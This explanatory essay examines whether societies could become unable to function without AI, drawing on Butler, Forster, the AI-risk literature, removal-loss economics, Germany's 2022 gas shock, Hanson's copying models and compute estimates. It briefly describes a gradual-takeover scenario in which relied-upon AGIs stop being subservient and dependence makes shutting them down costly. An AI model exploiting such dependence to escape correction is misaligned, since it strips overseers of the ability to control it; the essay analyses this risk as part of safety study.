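# Economic dependence on AI systems: could societies become unable to function without them?

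## What the claim says and where it came from

An organisation, industry or society is economically dependent on artificial intelligence when it can no longer do its work without AI systems, because the people who once did that work have moved on and taken their skills with them. Some writers on AI risk think societies could gradually become so dependent that switching the systems off would bring ordinary life to a halt. A sceptic can reply that economies have always relied on machines, and that people improvise when machines fail.

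A hypothetical hospital illustrates the dispute. Its billing office once employed forty clerks, who translated doctors' notes into the codes insurers require, submitted claims and contested refusals. The hospital then bought an AI system that did all of this faster and with fewer mistakes. Over four years the clerks retired, changed trade or moved to other departments. Then the system stops working. Doctors keep treating patients, so almost nobody notices for a few days. But no claims go out, payments stop within weeks, and the hospital has cash for sixty days. Nobody left at the hospital knows the current codes. Hiring and training new clerks would take about six months, if there is anyone to hire, and the other hospitals in the region all bought similar systems at about the same time.

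Reliance here means regular use of a system, whether or not the user could manage without it. The hospital relied on its AI from the first month, when its clerks were still there and could have taken the work back by the afternoon. Dependence means that losing the system would cause a large loss that nobody could repair in the time available. The hospital is dependent because it has sixty days to make a repair that takes six months. With a year's cash, it could finish the repair in time, and the loss would be expensive but manageable. Dependence is therefore a matter of degree, and reserves and deadlines affect it as much as skills do.

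Lock-in is the condition in which users stay with a technology or supplier because leaving costs too much, even if they would prefer an alternative. It often accompanies dependence but is distinct from it. If three firms sold interchangeable billing systems, the hospital could drop any one of them overnight but still be unable to function without at least one. A hospital that kept its forty clerks but signed a ten-year contract with a ruinous exit fee would be locked in, but it could keep working if the system broke down.

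Vulnerability also includes how likely a dependent user is to lose the system, for example through a fault, a supplier's bankruptcy or a government order. Suppose the hospital ran its billing on its own computers with an open-weight model, whose developer has published the trained file so that anyone with the hardware can run it. The clerks would still be gone and the hospital would depend on AI just as much, but a supplier could no longer stop the work by withdrawing its service.

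A copy is one running instance of an AI model. Many copies can run at once from the same trained file, so the hospital might use ten on a quiet day and three hundred at the end of the quarter. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people can. Billing does not require AGI, but AGI matters to the argument because it could also replace the people the hospital would turn to for help. If AI has replaced only billing clerks, the hospital can get by with borrowed bookkeepers or nurses who are good at paperwork. It has much less help available if AI has also replaced the bookkeepers, the people who train clerks and the agency that would have found them.

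### The argument in five premises

Set out in full, the argument that societies could become unable to function without AI goes like this:

1. AI becomes able to do most of the work that people now do.
2. Because software is cheap to copy, AI spreads quickly through the economy once it can do a job.
3. People and institutions then lose the capacity to do that work themselves.
4. Withdrawing the AI would therefore cost more than society could bear.
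5. Withdrawal could happen, by accident or by decision; or, even if it never does, being unable to choose it matters in itself.

None of these steps follows automatically from the one before. AI could do nearly all of a country's hospital billing while each hospital still kept a few clerks in practice. Fast adoption can also leave people less time to forget their skills. Copying might put AI into every billing office within a year, but a year later the former clerks would still remember most of the job, and an emergency appeal could bring many of them back. The dangerous sequence is fast adoption followed by a long period without failures, so that nobody has a reason to pay for unused skills. Slow adoption gives institutions more time to notice the problem, but it also gives a generation time to grow up without learning the job.

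The claim that the harm would be "more than society could bear" is the vaguest of the five, since it might mean a bad recession or mass deaths. How severe the harm would be depends on the kind of work that stops. If hospital billing failed, a government could tell insurers to pay each hospital last year's average until claims resume, leaving mainly an accounting backlog. No such order could replace the people who keep a power grid in balance. Anyone defending the argument has to say which work is like the grid and how much of it AI will be doing.

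The last premise combines two worries that different people hold. The first, a practical one, is that the system may become unavailable. The second is that a hospital that cannot refuse its supplier, or a public that cannot refuse its machines, has lost a choice it used to have, and perhaps also some control over what those machines do. The second worry applies even if the system never fails, so someone who expects perfectly reliable AI still has to address it.

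At the end of 2026 the premise about capability is not yet true, though it is much closer to true than it was a year earlier. Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2* describes one of the strongest models on sale, which works on ill-defined engineering problems for days and can coordinate more than a thousand subordinate AI agents. The model scores 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, which sets AI systems real freelance projects and counts the share of results that a paying client would accept. The best score was 2.5% when the index appeared in October 2025, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese report on the index, which puts the median project at 11.5 hours of work for a human professional. The report also mentions that US export controls cut short an evaluation of an earlier model, Fable 5, after 218 of the 240 projects, a small example of access being withdrawn. Staff jobs are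 proving harder. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, tested models on the regular work of their own research organisation, Epoch AI, and the leading models averaged 65% on the scoring rubric. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reported that none of the six models in a later test, including Fable 5.2, met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, calls the model "almost" AGI, but on a definition limited to intellectual tasks at a computer, which leaves out physical work and, by Mollick's own account, most actual jobs.

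### From Butler to the AI safety literature

The idea is much older than computers. In *Darwin among the Machines* (1863), a mock-solemn letter to a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, Samuel Butler supposed that machines were evolving with human help and would end up keeping people roughly as people keep horses and dogs. Butler's remedy was to destroy every machine at once. If anyone objected that this was impossible, he argued, that would prove that "the mischief is already done". On this view, people are enslaved if they can no longer get rid of the machines, however kindly the machines treat them. This test of servitude is too broad, because no modern country could give up farming either, and few people feel enslaved by it. Being unable to give up a technology is a reason for alarm only when combined with something else, such as a real chance of losing it suddenly or an inability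 to correct how it behaves.

Butler also imagined all the animals in Great Britain dying at the same moment that all foreign trade became impossible. The loss of human life, he said, would be fearful. The end of trade matters greatly because Britain could otherwise have bought meat and horses abroad, and the harm from a loss depends on what can replace the thing lost. Butler's purpose was to show how much machines depended on people. The machines of 1863 needed people to build, feed and repair them, and would have fared as badly without humanity as Britain without its animals.

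The letter was the first part Butler wrote of *Erewhon* (1872), a satirical novel about a country that has destroyed its machines. According to a treatise in the novel, people stripped of every machine, and of the knowledge needed to make new ones, would be extinct in six weeks. The condition about knowledge matters because people who lost their tools but remembered how to make them could rebuild after a few hard years.

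E. M. Forster's *The Machine Stops* (1909) is a story about that second predicament. Its characters live in single underground rooms, where a worldwide Machine feeds, clothes and houses them and carries their conversation. First, the authorities abolish respirators, the only means of visiting the surface, because nobody with advanced opinions wants to go there. The few people who understand the whole Machine die, leaving full directions, but each of their successors masters only a part. Then small faults appear in the music, the artificial fruit and the bath water. People complain at first, then get used to them. When the beds fail to arrive, the committee in charge of repairs admits that the Mending Apparatus itself needs repair. Someone proposes that the inhabitants of Sumatra learn how the central power station in France works. Light and air soon fail, and people in the tunnels scream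 for respirators.

Forster stipulated a single Machine with no rival and no manual controls, so the story has no value as evidence. It is useful because it separates several losses that the billing office example combines. People first gave up the spare equipment willingly, when doing so did no harm. Then they lost their understanding of the whole Machine, though every post still had a competent person in it. Last, they lost the means of repair, which depended on the thing that needed repair. The story's survivors are exiles whom the Machine's people call the Homeless. They have learned to live on the surface without depending on anything underground.

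The modern statement of the idea comes from Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", whose bombs killed three people over seventeen years. Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, found the passage in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, which didn't name Kaczynski as the author until the next page. Joy reprinted it in *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000), an essay for *Wired* magazine. He called Kaczynski's crimes murderous and, in his view, criminally insane, but still saw "some merit in the reasoning".

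Kaczynski assumes that machines come to do everything better than people. He expects humanity to drift into dependence on them, rather than either of the usual stories, in which humanity hands over power on purpose or the machines seize it. People let machines make more of their decisions because the machines' decisions turn out better. Meanwhile society grows more complicated, until people can no longer intelligently make the decisions that keep the system running. By then, he writes, turning the machines off "would amount to suicide".

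This goes further than the hospital case. The hospital has lost the clerks' knowledge, but people once had it and could learn it again from the insurers' manuals. Kaczynski describes work that has become too complex for people to do, as if years of machines negotiating with machines had made billing rules too intricate for anyone to learn. The passage does not show that this must happen. A society in that position might go back to simpler rules and accept being poorer. Whether that counts as suicide depends on how much poorer it would be and whether the simpler arrangements could still feed everyone. Kaczynski's account of the drift into dependence is more persuasive, because the drift could happen without malice or mistakes, through a long series of choices that each look sensible to the person making them.

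*Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015), a survey first published online in December 2014, set out the idea for an academic readership. It describes two routes by which AGI might lead to catastrophe. One is a sudden jump in the number or intelligence of AGIs. The other is a gradual process in which humanity relies on AGIs more, and they make a growing share of decisions and become ever harder to replace, even if they stop being subservient. Sotala and Yampolskiy's sense of power includes both giving orders and carrying out human decisions in a way that leaves the decision maker reliant. An AGI that performs countless low-level tasks for a company can therefore hold power over it, just as one that acts as its chief executive can.

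Sotala and Yampolskiy's explanation of how this would happen is mostly economic. Employers automate when a machine costs less than a salary, but the narrow AI of 2014 often needed heavy modification or a complete redesign for each new task. An AGI that could learn many jobs would remove much of that expense. If cheap hardware were already plentiful when the software arrived, thousands or millions of AGIs could run at once. The economist Robin Hanson had been working on a similar possibility since the 1990s. Sotala and Yampolskiy acknowledge that the need to train AGIs for some jobs would slow adoption, though fast computers might shorten the training. They then say, in a single sentence, that humans could become dependent on AGIs if AGIs end up doing the vast majority of work. "Could" is appropriate because they don't specify how quickly skills would fade, which work would be hardest to take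 back, or what the attempt would cost.

Later writing develops the social side more than the economic one. In Sotala's *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, a summary of a longer paper, one scenario has companies, governments and individuals choosing to hand functions to narrow AI systems. Upgrades gradually make some of those systems general. People know that letting them run things is risky, but by then a great deal depends on them, they make money and they deliver what people want. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter on AI safety, list "enfeeblement", in which people come to depend on AI for mental tasks they used to do themselves, among the systemic risks, which can arise without any single AI system behaving badly. The hospital's problem is similar but not quite the same, because the hospital cannot send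 out a bill even if its forty former clerks are as sharp as ever and happy in better jobs.

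## How to measure dependence on an input

A hospital's billing software might cost less than one percent of its budget, yet the hospital would run out of money without it. An input's price mostly reflects suppliers' costs, so it is a poor measure of the damage from losing the input, which depends on what the buyer could use instead. A better measure of dependence is removal loss, the share of output lost over a stated period when an input is removed. For the hospital, removal loss is close to zero over a weekend, very large over the third and fourth months, and modest over five years if the hospital survives.

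### Why spending is a poor guide

Economists still have a good reason to look at spending. In 1978 Charles Hulten proved that, for a small shock, the percentage change in a country's output equals the affected producer's sales as a share of GDP, multiplied by the size of the shock. If oil sales are 2% of GDP and oil producers become 1% less efficient, output falls by 0.02%. The result requires perfect competition but holds however complex the supply chains are (Baqaee 2025, *How Microeconomic Disruptions Affect the Macroeconomy*). Under perfect competition, buyers keep buying an input until the last unit is worth only its price, so the price measures the harm from losing that unit.

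The price does not measure the harm from losing the other units. A hospital that loses 1% of its computing time can drop its least useful task, but one that loses 90% has to drop tasks it would have paid far more to keep. *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks* (Baqaee and Farhi, 2019) showed that Hulten's theorem can therefore fail badly for large shocks. The theorem gives the same answer for Walmart and electricity production because each has sales of about 4% of US GDP, but losing most of the country's electricity would do more damage than losing most of its Walmarts.

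When an essential input becomes scarce, its price rises faster than its quantity falls, so its share of spending goes up. Baqaee and Farhi correct for this by estimating the damage as the shock multiplied by the average of the input's shares before and after it. World oil sales rose from 2% of GDP in 1972 to almost 8% in 1980, and the correction raises the estimated cost of the decade's oil shocks from 0.23% to 0.61% of world output. Even the higher estimate is small because most of the world's oil kept flowing.

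Both calculations assume that prices have had time to direct the remaining supply to where it is most useful. Elliott and Jackson (2025), in *Supply Chain Disruptions, the Structure of Production Networks, and the Impact of Globalization*, modelled what happens before then. Suppose the world's $500 billion market for integrated circuits becomes 5% less productive. In the long run this costs about $25 billion, because circuits become 5% more expensive. In the short run it can cost about $250 billion, because a 5% shortage can stop 5% of the production of everything that contains a circuit. A carmaker, for example, cannot finish a car that is missing a six-cent chip. Elliott and Jackson quote the economist Larry Summers, who said that without electricity "there wasn't really going to be much economy". He was responding to an argument he imagined colleagues making, that losing 80% of electricity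 could not cost more than about 3% because electricity is only 4% of the economy.

### A formula for the loss

Economists often describe how well one input can stand in for another with a single number, the elasticity of substitution, written σ. It is the percentage by which users shift the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by one percent. Below 1, each input is hard to do without. At zero, the two work only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. A standard formula turns this number into a removal loss:

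Y = [a·A^ρ + (1−a)·L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where σ = 1/(1−ρ)

Y is output, A is the amount of AI and L is the amount of human labour, counting skill as well as hours. Both inputs start at 1, so output also starts at 1, and a is then AI's share of spending. For a 1% cut in AI, Hulten's theorem works well. If a is 0.05, output falls by about 0.05% whether σ is 0.5 or 2. For a 90% cut, the theorem gives a loss of 4.5%, and the formula gives very different answers:

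| AI's share of spending (a) | Loss from a 90% cut, σ = 0.5 | Loss from a 90% cut, σ = 2 | Loss from total removal, σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 31% | 7% | 10% |
| 60% | 84% | 65% | 84% |

While AI is a small part of the economy, the harm from losing it depends almost entirely on how easily people can do its work. Once AI accounts for most spending, losing it does severe harm even if people are good substitutes.

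If AI is removed entirely and σ is 1 or less, the formula gives zero output, however small AI's share was. That can't be right as a permanent result, because the world produced plenty before modern AI existed. It makes sense only for a period too short for people to return to the old methods, or for a society that no longer has them.

With σ at 2 and a at 0.6, total removal leaves 16% of output, which is what the same people would have produced if they had never had AI. In this example AI had made them about six times richer, and losing it takes that gain away. If years of disuse have also halved human skill, so that L is 0.5, output falls to 8%, half of what people could have produced if they had never adopted AI. This difference matters for the argument about dependence because a society that falls well below its earlier standard of living has been harmed by relying on the technology, in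 addition to losing its benefits.

The formula underestimates the losses in the first few days of a failure because it assumes that every remaining worker immediately does something useful. Elliott and Jackson warn that a low elasticity does not reproduce a sudden stop, in which people and machines stand idle while waiting for a missing part. The formula also treats AI as one uniform input, although people could take back some of its tasks far more easily than others.

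### How the loss changes with time

Elasticity tends to rise as firms have more time to adjust. A glassworks probably cannot switch its furnace from gas to oil overnight, but it may be able to within a year. Economists call this the Le Chatelier principle. Elliott and Jackson cite two studies of supply chains that fit the pattern. Firms could hardly replace one input with another within a quarter, but they had some room to do so over a year. In the first row of the table, a rise in σ from 0.5 to 2 would shrink the loss from 31% to 7%, even if none of the lost AI were restored.

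But firms do not always have that long. *Rigidity and default in production networks* (2026) models an economy in which firms cannot adjust production smoothly and a shortage can set off a chain of defaults. A failure in one industry can then cost much more than Hulten's theorem implies. The hospital, too, would run out of cash before its new clerks were ready.

Some losses also grow with time. Baqaee describes a simulated trade war in which US consumption falls by 0.6% if the stock of buildings and machines stays fixed, but by as much as 2.6% once that stock has had time to shrink. Measuring a removal loss over one year can therefore miss later damage, even though measuring it over a day can exaggerate the danger.

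### The German gas dispute

Germany provided a rare public test of these ideas. Russia supplied 55% of its gas when it invaded Ukraine. Less than two weeks later, in March 2022, Bachmann, Baqaee and colleagues estimated in *What if?* that a sudden end to Russian energy imports would reduce German GDP by between 0.5% and 3% in the short run, which they called substantial but manageable.

The forecasters argued that even a little substitution would make the loss much smaller. *The Power of Substitution* (Moll, Schularick and Zachmann, 2023), a retrospective by two of the forecasters and a colleague, illustrates this with the same kind of formula. Gas was about 1% of German spending, so a 20% cut in gas reduces output by 20% if σ = 0, but by only 2.7% if σ = 0.05 and 0.2% if σ = 1. The forecasters also argued that a whole economy is more flexible than any of its factories. A chemical plant may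 have no replacement for gas, but its customers can buy the chemical from abroad.

Many Germans found this reckless. The head of BASF, the country's largest chemical company, asked whether Germany wanted to destroy its entire economy, and Chancellor Olaf Scholz called such use of mathematical models irresponsible. Tom Krebs published a rival forecast, *Economic consequences of a sudden stop of energy imports*, in which missing supply cut GDP by 3.2% to 8% and weaker demand cut it by another 2% to 4%. If Germany could easily find other gas, the loss from missing supply fell to between 1.2% and 3%.

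Geerolf made the sharpest technical criticism in *The “Baqaee-Farhi approach” and a Russian gas embargo*, first presented in April 2022. In the forecasters' own formula, a 30% cut in gas reduces GDP by 2.3% if the elasticity of substitution (σ) is 0.1 but by 15.3% if it is 0.04, and nobody knew the elasticity that precisely. A quarter of the published estimates Geerolf examined were 0.05 or lower, which implies a loss above 11%. Geerolf also doubted that the elasticity stays constant. A chemical company can find another source of heat but cannot replace gas as a raw material, so substitution may get harder as the shortage deepens. Substitution could easily get harder in an AI shortage too, since users would take back the simple tasks first.

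Russia began to cut deliveries in June 2022 and stopped the Nord Stream 1 pipeline, the main direct route, at the end of August. According to Moll and colleagues, the missing Russian gas equaled 41% of Germany's usual consumption from July 2022 to March 2023. Extra imports, mostly from Norway and by ship, replaced 33 of those 41 percentage points. Germany used about 20% less gas than usual, and part of the supply went into storage. Production fell by close to 20% in energy-intensive industries but only slightly in the rest of industry. BASF cut ammonia production at its main German site and brought in ammonia from elsewhere, including its own plants abroad.

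Moll and colleagues reported a mild contraction of 0.4% in the last quarter of 2022 and stagnation afterwards. Later revisions are somewhat worse. *Gross domestic product (GDP), 2nd quarter of 2026* (2026), from the German statistical office Destatis, shows that output fell by 0.3% in the last quarter of 2022 and by 0.7% in the next, and did not pass its summer 2022 level until the second quarter of 2026. Clean Energy Wire, a news service, reported in May 2026 that production in energy-intensive industries was still about 15% lower than when the war began.

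The critics still disagree. In *Can Price Controls Be Optimal?*, Krebs and Weber (2024) estimate that Germany lost 4% of GDP in one year to the energy crisis, mainly because the crisis interrupted the recovery from the pandemic. They also found GDP 7% below its pre-pandemic trend at the start of 2024. That figure is probably too high for gas alone, because a comparison with trend includes everything else that held Germany back. Actual growth figures understate the loss, because they leave out the recovery that Germany might otherwise have had. By either measure, the forecasts of a 12% collapse were wrong, and the moderate forecast was about right or somewhat low.

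The two sides also disagree about why the adjustment worked. Moll and colleagues stress prices and open markets, while Krebs and Weber give more credit to the government, which bought gas at almost any price. Hassan (2023), in *Discussion of The Power of Substitution*, accepts the forecast but adds that good policy was key, since the model works only if people still have a reason to save gas. Moll and colleagues attribute less than 13% of the gas saved in 2022 to milder temperatures.

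The German case is limited as a guide to AI mainly because Germany lost a supplier but kept the technology, and could burn Norwegian gas in the same boilers. The nearest equivalent would be a country that loses one company's models while several others remain on sale, and the German experience is fairly reassuring about that. It is much less reassuring about losing all capable models at once, because there would be no replacement to import.

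### Electricity, farming, calculators and trade

Reliance on electricity easily meets the definition of dependence. A long blackout stops most work within hours, and backup generators can keep a hospital running but not a city. People accept this dependence because the benefits are huge and because engineers know how to restart a grid, a skill they still have during a blackout.

Farming accounts for only a percent or two of output in rich countries, but no quantity of other goods can replace food. If all farming stopped, stocks would hide the loss for a few weeks, but over a year it would be fatal. The removal loss is therefore as large as it can be. The chance of suffering it is tiny, because farming is spread across a great many farms with different weather and different owners, and hardly anything could stop them all at once. Farming also shows that people may not survive a return to an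 earlier standard of living. The methods of two centuries ago fed a much smaller population and could not feed today's.

People have become worse at arithmetic by hand since they began using pocket calculators, but they haven't become very dependent on them. Many adults would struggle with long division. If every calculator vanished, bookkeepers would have a few difficult weeks, but they would relearn the method from a school textbook well before the delay did lasting harm.

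Trade between countries is harder to classify, because it both creates dependence and relieves it. Germany was exposed to Russia through gas pipelines, and it got through the winter by buying gas from other countries. Elliott and Jackson measure one country's power over another by how much damage it can inflict for each unit of damage to its own industries. Their example is China's rare-earth metals and magnets, which are a fairly small industry in China but an essential input to valuable production in the United States. Two countries can also hold such power over each other through different goods, which gives both a reason for restraint. A country with many trading partners may lose a great deal if all its trade ends, but no single partner can end all of it.

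### What would have to be different about AI

Every civilisation depends on its tools. A sceptic can reply to worries about AI, as to Butler's, that removing any very useful technology would cause a large loss, and that this alone is not a reason to avoid it. The worry about AI has to rest on some feature that electricity and farming lack.

The most important candidate, raised by the hospital example, is that AI could also replace the people who would help after a failure. Moll and colleagues collected thirty-six cases of German firms and households that found ways to use less gas or to import goods whose production needs it. If AI did the work of the engineers, buyers and managers who found those substitutes, losing it would remove both the input and much of the ability to find an alternative. A power cut doesn't reduce human skill, but long use of AI could reduce L in the formula before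 any failure and keep σ low for longer afterwards. This depends on how much skills actually fade, which is an empirical question.

AI would also have to be easier to lose all at once than farming. The sceptic's comparison would be strong if thousands of unrelated systems did the work, but much weaker if most of the economy ran on a few models that one flaw or one government order could stop.

AI also differs from electricity in that people might need to shut down an AI system because it was pursuing the wrong goals. They have never needed to shut down a power grid for that reason. Shutdown would then be a safeguard, and a high removal loss would make it economically damaging to use.

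A trained model is a file, and its owner can store spare copies almost for free. After an accident, a firm with a good copy and working computers could be running again within hours, whereas a ruined harvest takes a season to replace. The removal loss from a technical fault could therefore be short-lived even in an economy that uses AI for nearly everything, which favours the sceptic. Spare copies would help much less if the computers were gone, if the law forbade using the model, or if every copy had the same fault.

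## How copying could put AI into most jobs quickly

Cheap copying helps a firm recover from a technical fault, and it could also fill an entire occupation with copies of one good software-based worker. In *If Uploads Come First* (1994), the economist Robin Hanson explored this possibility for a kind of software that still does not exist. He supposed that human-level AI would prove too hard to design, and that engineers would instead scan a human brain and simulate it on a computer. He called the result an upload. Its makers would not need to understand how it thought, just as programmers can move old software to a new machine without understanding it.

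### The contract lawyer

Hanson imagines an upload who works as a contract lawyer. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her. The original will keep her job, her spouse and her possessions, so the copy will start with her skills and little else. She doesn't much care whether there are more people like her. Hanson thinks she might well agree if she expects the copy to find life worth living, which depends on whether a lawyer's wages will cover some minimum standard of living. If wages are comfortably above that minimum, the copy could start out owing the price of its own computer.

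A copy of an upload lawyer needs no childhood or law school and can start earning at once. As long as wages stay above the minimum an upload will accept, it makes sense to add a second copy, then a third. Most uploads might refuse to be copied, but a few willing ones are enough to supply the whole market. If there are too many of them to collude to keep wages high, wages for contract law fall to nearly the lowest amount any upload lawyer will accept. There are then more contract lawyers than before, a large fraction of them copies of one woman, and many of the people who used to do the work have lost their jobs.

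Hanson also expected uploads to enter trades that none of them had experience in. If a trade paid enough to cover the cost of learning it, investors would lend money for copies that intended to learn it. Hanson thought this would be slower, because people learn most of a job by watching and working with colleagues. Early uploads would also lack ordinary bodies, so janitors would keep their jobs longer than programmers.

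Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, compared the cost of producing a human worker with that of producing a digital one. A person typically needs two to three decades before doing productive work, and raising a child to 18 in the United States cost between $216,000 and $252,000 on average. A digital mind costs only the hardware to run it. Employers don't pay to raise their workers, so that expense hardly affects whether they hire a person or a machine. The time matters more because it limits how quickly the supply of workers can grow. If the demand for nurses doubles, higher wages can attract people from other jobs, but it takes a generation to raise more people. Digital minds can be copied as fast as someone can find computers to run them.

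### What changes when the worker is an AI model

Several steps in Hanson's argument apply only to simulated people, who would have to agree to be copied, borrow money and decide whether life is worth living. An AI model that works without a wage can be copied without these steps. Hanson also predicted that copying would favour uploads willing to work for very little, until their values dominated the population. That prediction assumes that workers' values determine how many copies they make of themselves. The owners of today's models decide how many copies to run, and they profit from another copy whenever its work sells for more than the cost of chips and electricity.

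The main economic argument still holds. Once one copy can do a job, another can do it too, and competition pushes the price of the work towards the cost of running a copy. That cost replaces the lawyer's minimum wage in the argument, and it could be much lower. The argument also no longer depends on finding a few unusually willing lawyers. A 2016 Econlib review of Hanson's book *The Age of Em* made the related point that Hanson greatly overstated the difference between a world of uploads and one with general AI.

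Unlike the copied lawyer, who has already practised contract law, a general AI model may have extensive legal knowledge but no information about a particular firm's clients. If the model were copied a thousand times, every copy would need to learn the same things.

Hanson suggested that a family of uploads might limit its own numbers and charge well above running costs to recover the expense of training the first one, much as software companies do. An AI company with no close competitor could do the same with copies of its model. This would be harder if a good open-weight model were available, because rivals could run that model and charge less.

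### Hanson's growth models

In a later paper, Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, put the idea into a standard model of economic growth:

Y = A·L^α·K^β·M^γ

Y is output, A is the general level of technology, L is labour, M is ordinary computers and K is all other capital, including education. The exponents α, β and γ measure how strongly output responds to each input. Hanson then wrote labour as L = H + U, where H is human labour and U is the labour of machines intelligent enough to replace it. Adding the two makes people and machines perfect substitutes, which is a stronger assumption than the elasticity of 2 in the earlier table.

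In Hanson's model, nobody builds machine workers while computers are expensive. Ordinary computers make people more productive, and wages rise along with output per person. Once computers are cheap enough to make machine labour profitable, investors add machine workers until an hour of labour earns no more than it costs to have a computer do the same work. After that, wages fall as fast as computer prices. Hanson assumed that those prices halve every two years, so a $40 hourly wage would take almost nine years to fall to $2, which gives workers some time to adjust even in this model.

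With values that Hanson considered conservative, his model has the world economy growing by 4.3% a year before machine intelligence and 45% a year after it, so output doubles every 18 months instead of every 16 years. Growth speeds up because labour can increase as fast as people can afford computers, rather than only as fast as the human population. If customers insist on human service for some work, output doubles every 27 months and human wages rise again.

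Hanson assumed, however, that investors can instantly produce machine workers and put them to work. The model therefore leaves out chip shortages and training, so it cannot be used to estimate how long either would delay the change. It is better evidence about the eventual state of an economy with cheap machine labour, and more recent theory supports that part of Hanson's conclusion. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) reviewed several kinds of growth model and found that fully automating production would dramatically raise growth and reduce labour's share of income.

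In *Economics Of The Singularity*, a 2008 essay in IEEE Spectrum, Hanson treated machine intelligence as a possible successor to the agricultural and industrial revolutions. He wrote that if growth sped up as much as it had in those two transitions, the world economy would soon double every week to every month (passage reprinted in Econlib, 2008). Two past transitions are very little evidence for a third. Hanson had earlier projected a median date of around 2025 for a move to doubling times of one to two years, but the world economy is still growing at an ordinary pace.

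If wages fall, who would buy all this output, since most people buy things with what they earn? In *The Economic Implications of Intelligent Machines* (2009), Hanson replied that people could live on income from capital, provided they kept a constant share of it. Total wealth would rise, so a person who owned shares in the right companies could stop working and still get richer. Hanson suggested that people diversify their savings early, and that governments tax copies and compensate the losers rather than ban copying. None of this preserves anyone's ability to do the work. If the AI stopped, a population of rich shareholders would have as much trouble as the hospital finding someone who knew the billing codes.

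### A two-dollar worker and a forty-dollar wage

How quickly people lose their jobs depends on the supply of chips as well as the cost of running a copy. Suppose a copy costs $2 an hour to run and does work that pays people $40 an hour. Suppose too that employers want five million workers at about that wage, and that each copy replaces one of them.

If chips are plentiful and several companies offer the same service, each can win customers by charging a little less than the others, so the price falls towards $2. Few people can live on that, so nearly all human workers leave the occupation. Employers may want much more of the work at $2 than they did at $40, but the extra work would go to more copies rather than to people.

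Now suppose there are only enough chips for one million copies. Employers still need four million people and have to pay them close to $40 an hour. An employer who would otherwise hire a person at that wage will pay almost as much for a copy, so whoever owns the chips can keep about $38 an hour on each copy, or $76 billion in total over a working year of 2,000 hours. The million people who lost their jobs may push wages down a little as they look for other work, but most people in the occupation keep their jobs.

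A third possibility is that a single company has plenty of chips. It could charge $39, and every employer would save a dollar by switching. Almost as many human jobs would disappear as under competition, although the work would hardly be any cheaper.

| Situation | Price of an hour's work | Who gets most of the gain | People still in the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plentiful chips, competing suppliers | Close to $2 | Buyers | Very few |
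| Plentiful chips, one supplier | Just under $40 | The supplier | Very few |
| Chips for one million copies | Close to $40 | Owners of chips | About four million |

The last column matters most for dependence. Four million people who still do the work every day are a large fallback capacity, and they could train others if the AI copies stopped working. A chip shortage therefore unintentionally protects society's ability to manage without AI. A low price for AI work is a poor warning sign, because a single supplier could replace all the workers in the occupation while the price barely changed.

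A shortage of chips also affects which jobs AI takes first. If the same chips could do programming worth $80 an hour, their owners would not use them for $40 work until they had met the demand for programmers. So a lower-paid job may be safe during a shortage even if AI could do it for $2 an hour.

### How many AI workers the chips could run

The example's gap between $2 and $40 is realistic for some work. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that an hour of debugging by a software engineer cost $50 to $100, and that OpenAI's GPT-5 could do the same task for $1 to $10, if it could do it at all.

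In the same analysis, Epoch estimated how many digital workers OpenAI could deploy on tasks its models could already do. It used press reports to estimate that OpenAI ran its models on hardware equivalent to 480,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. From this and figures on ChatGPT's use, it estimated that the models produced about 19 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) a day.

Converting tokens into an equivalent number of workers is much harder. If a person thinks at 380 words a minute for eight hours, a day's thought is about 240,000 tokens, and OpenAI's daily output matches that of 80 million people. But GPT-5 used between 100,000 and a million tokens on software tasks that take a person one hour, and at that rate the same output equals the work of only 2.4 million to 24 million people. Epoch combined the two methods and got a median estimate of 7 million workers, with a 90% confidence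 interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. Dividing OpenAI's computing power by a common estimate of the human brain's gives about 100,000 workers.

Other estimates from around that time give similar numbers, but they support the figure less well than they seem to. caseymilkweed's *Compute as People* equates half an hour on one H100 with an hour of expert labour, again only for tasks that models can do. At that rate, OpenAI's 480,000 chips running day and night would be worth about 4 million full-time workers. 01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) estimates 6.8 million for the whole world. One of its methods divides the industry's revenue, about $90 billion a year, by the monthly cost of an AI employee that writes 57.6 million tokens. Revenue measures how much AI work customers buy, which can be far less than the chips could do. If both estimates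 measured capacity, the figure for one company should not be so close to the figure for the world.

The largest recent estimate is a projection by Li and Bye (2026) in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*. They estimated how many AI chips could exist, using actual and projected shipments from 2025 to 2027 of high-bandwidth memory, a component that limits chip production. They then multiplied that number by how many agents, or continuously running sessions of a model, each chip could run at once. The result is 33 million to 171 million agents using the most capable models, according to Epoch AI's research summary page, *Economic impact of AI*. Because agents can work nights and weekends, their hours would equal those of about 140 million to 700 million full-time employees, compared with around 100 million knowledge workers in the United States. With an efficient open-weight model,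 DeepSeek V4 Pro, the same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents.

These are counts of hours, and an agent can spend an hour producing nothing of value. Li and Bye also counted chips shipped, but some of those will sit unused until data centres open, and companies will use others to train new models. The safest conclusion is that by the end of 2027 there could be enough hardware to do most computer-based work in a large country, if the software were good enough and companies used the hardware for that work.

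### Chips, power and the price of last year's model

For now, the world looks more like the example with one million copies. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimated in May that the world's capacity to produce tokens was growing about 3.4-fold a year, while demand was growing roughly tenfold. Anthropic had already cut its customers' quotas at busy hours. Epoch expected the best models to become more expensive and ordinary users to move to smaller ones. It called its estimates highly uncertain, partly because only the companies know how large the models behind current demand are. In November, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* still said that demand for chips exceeded supply.

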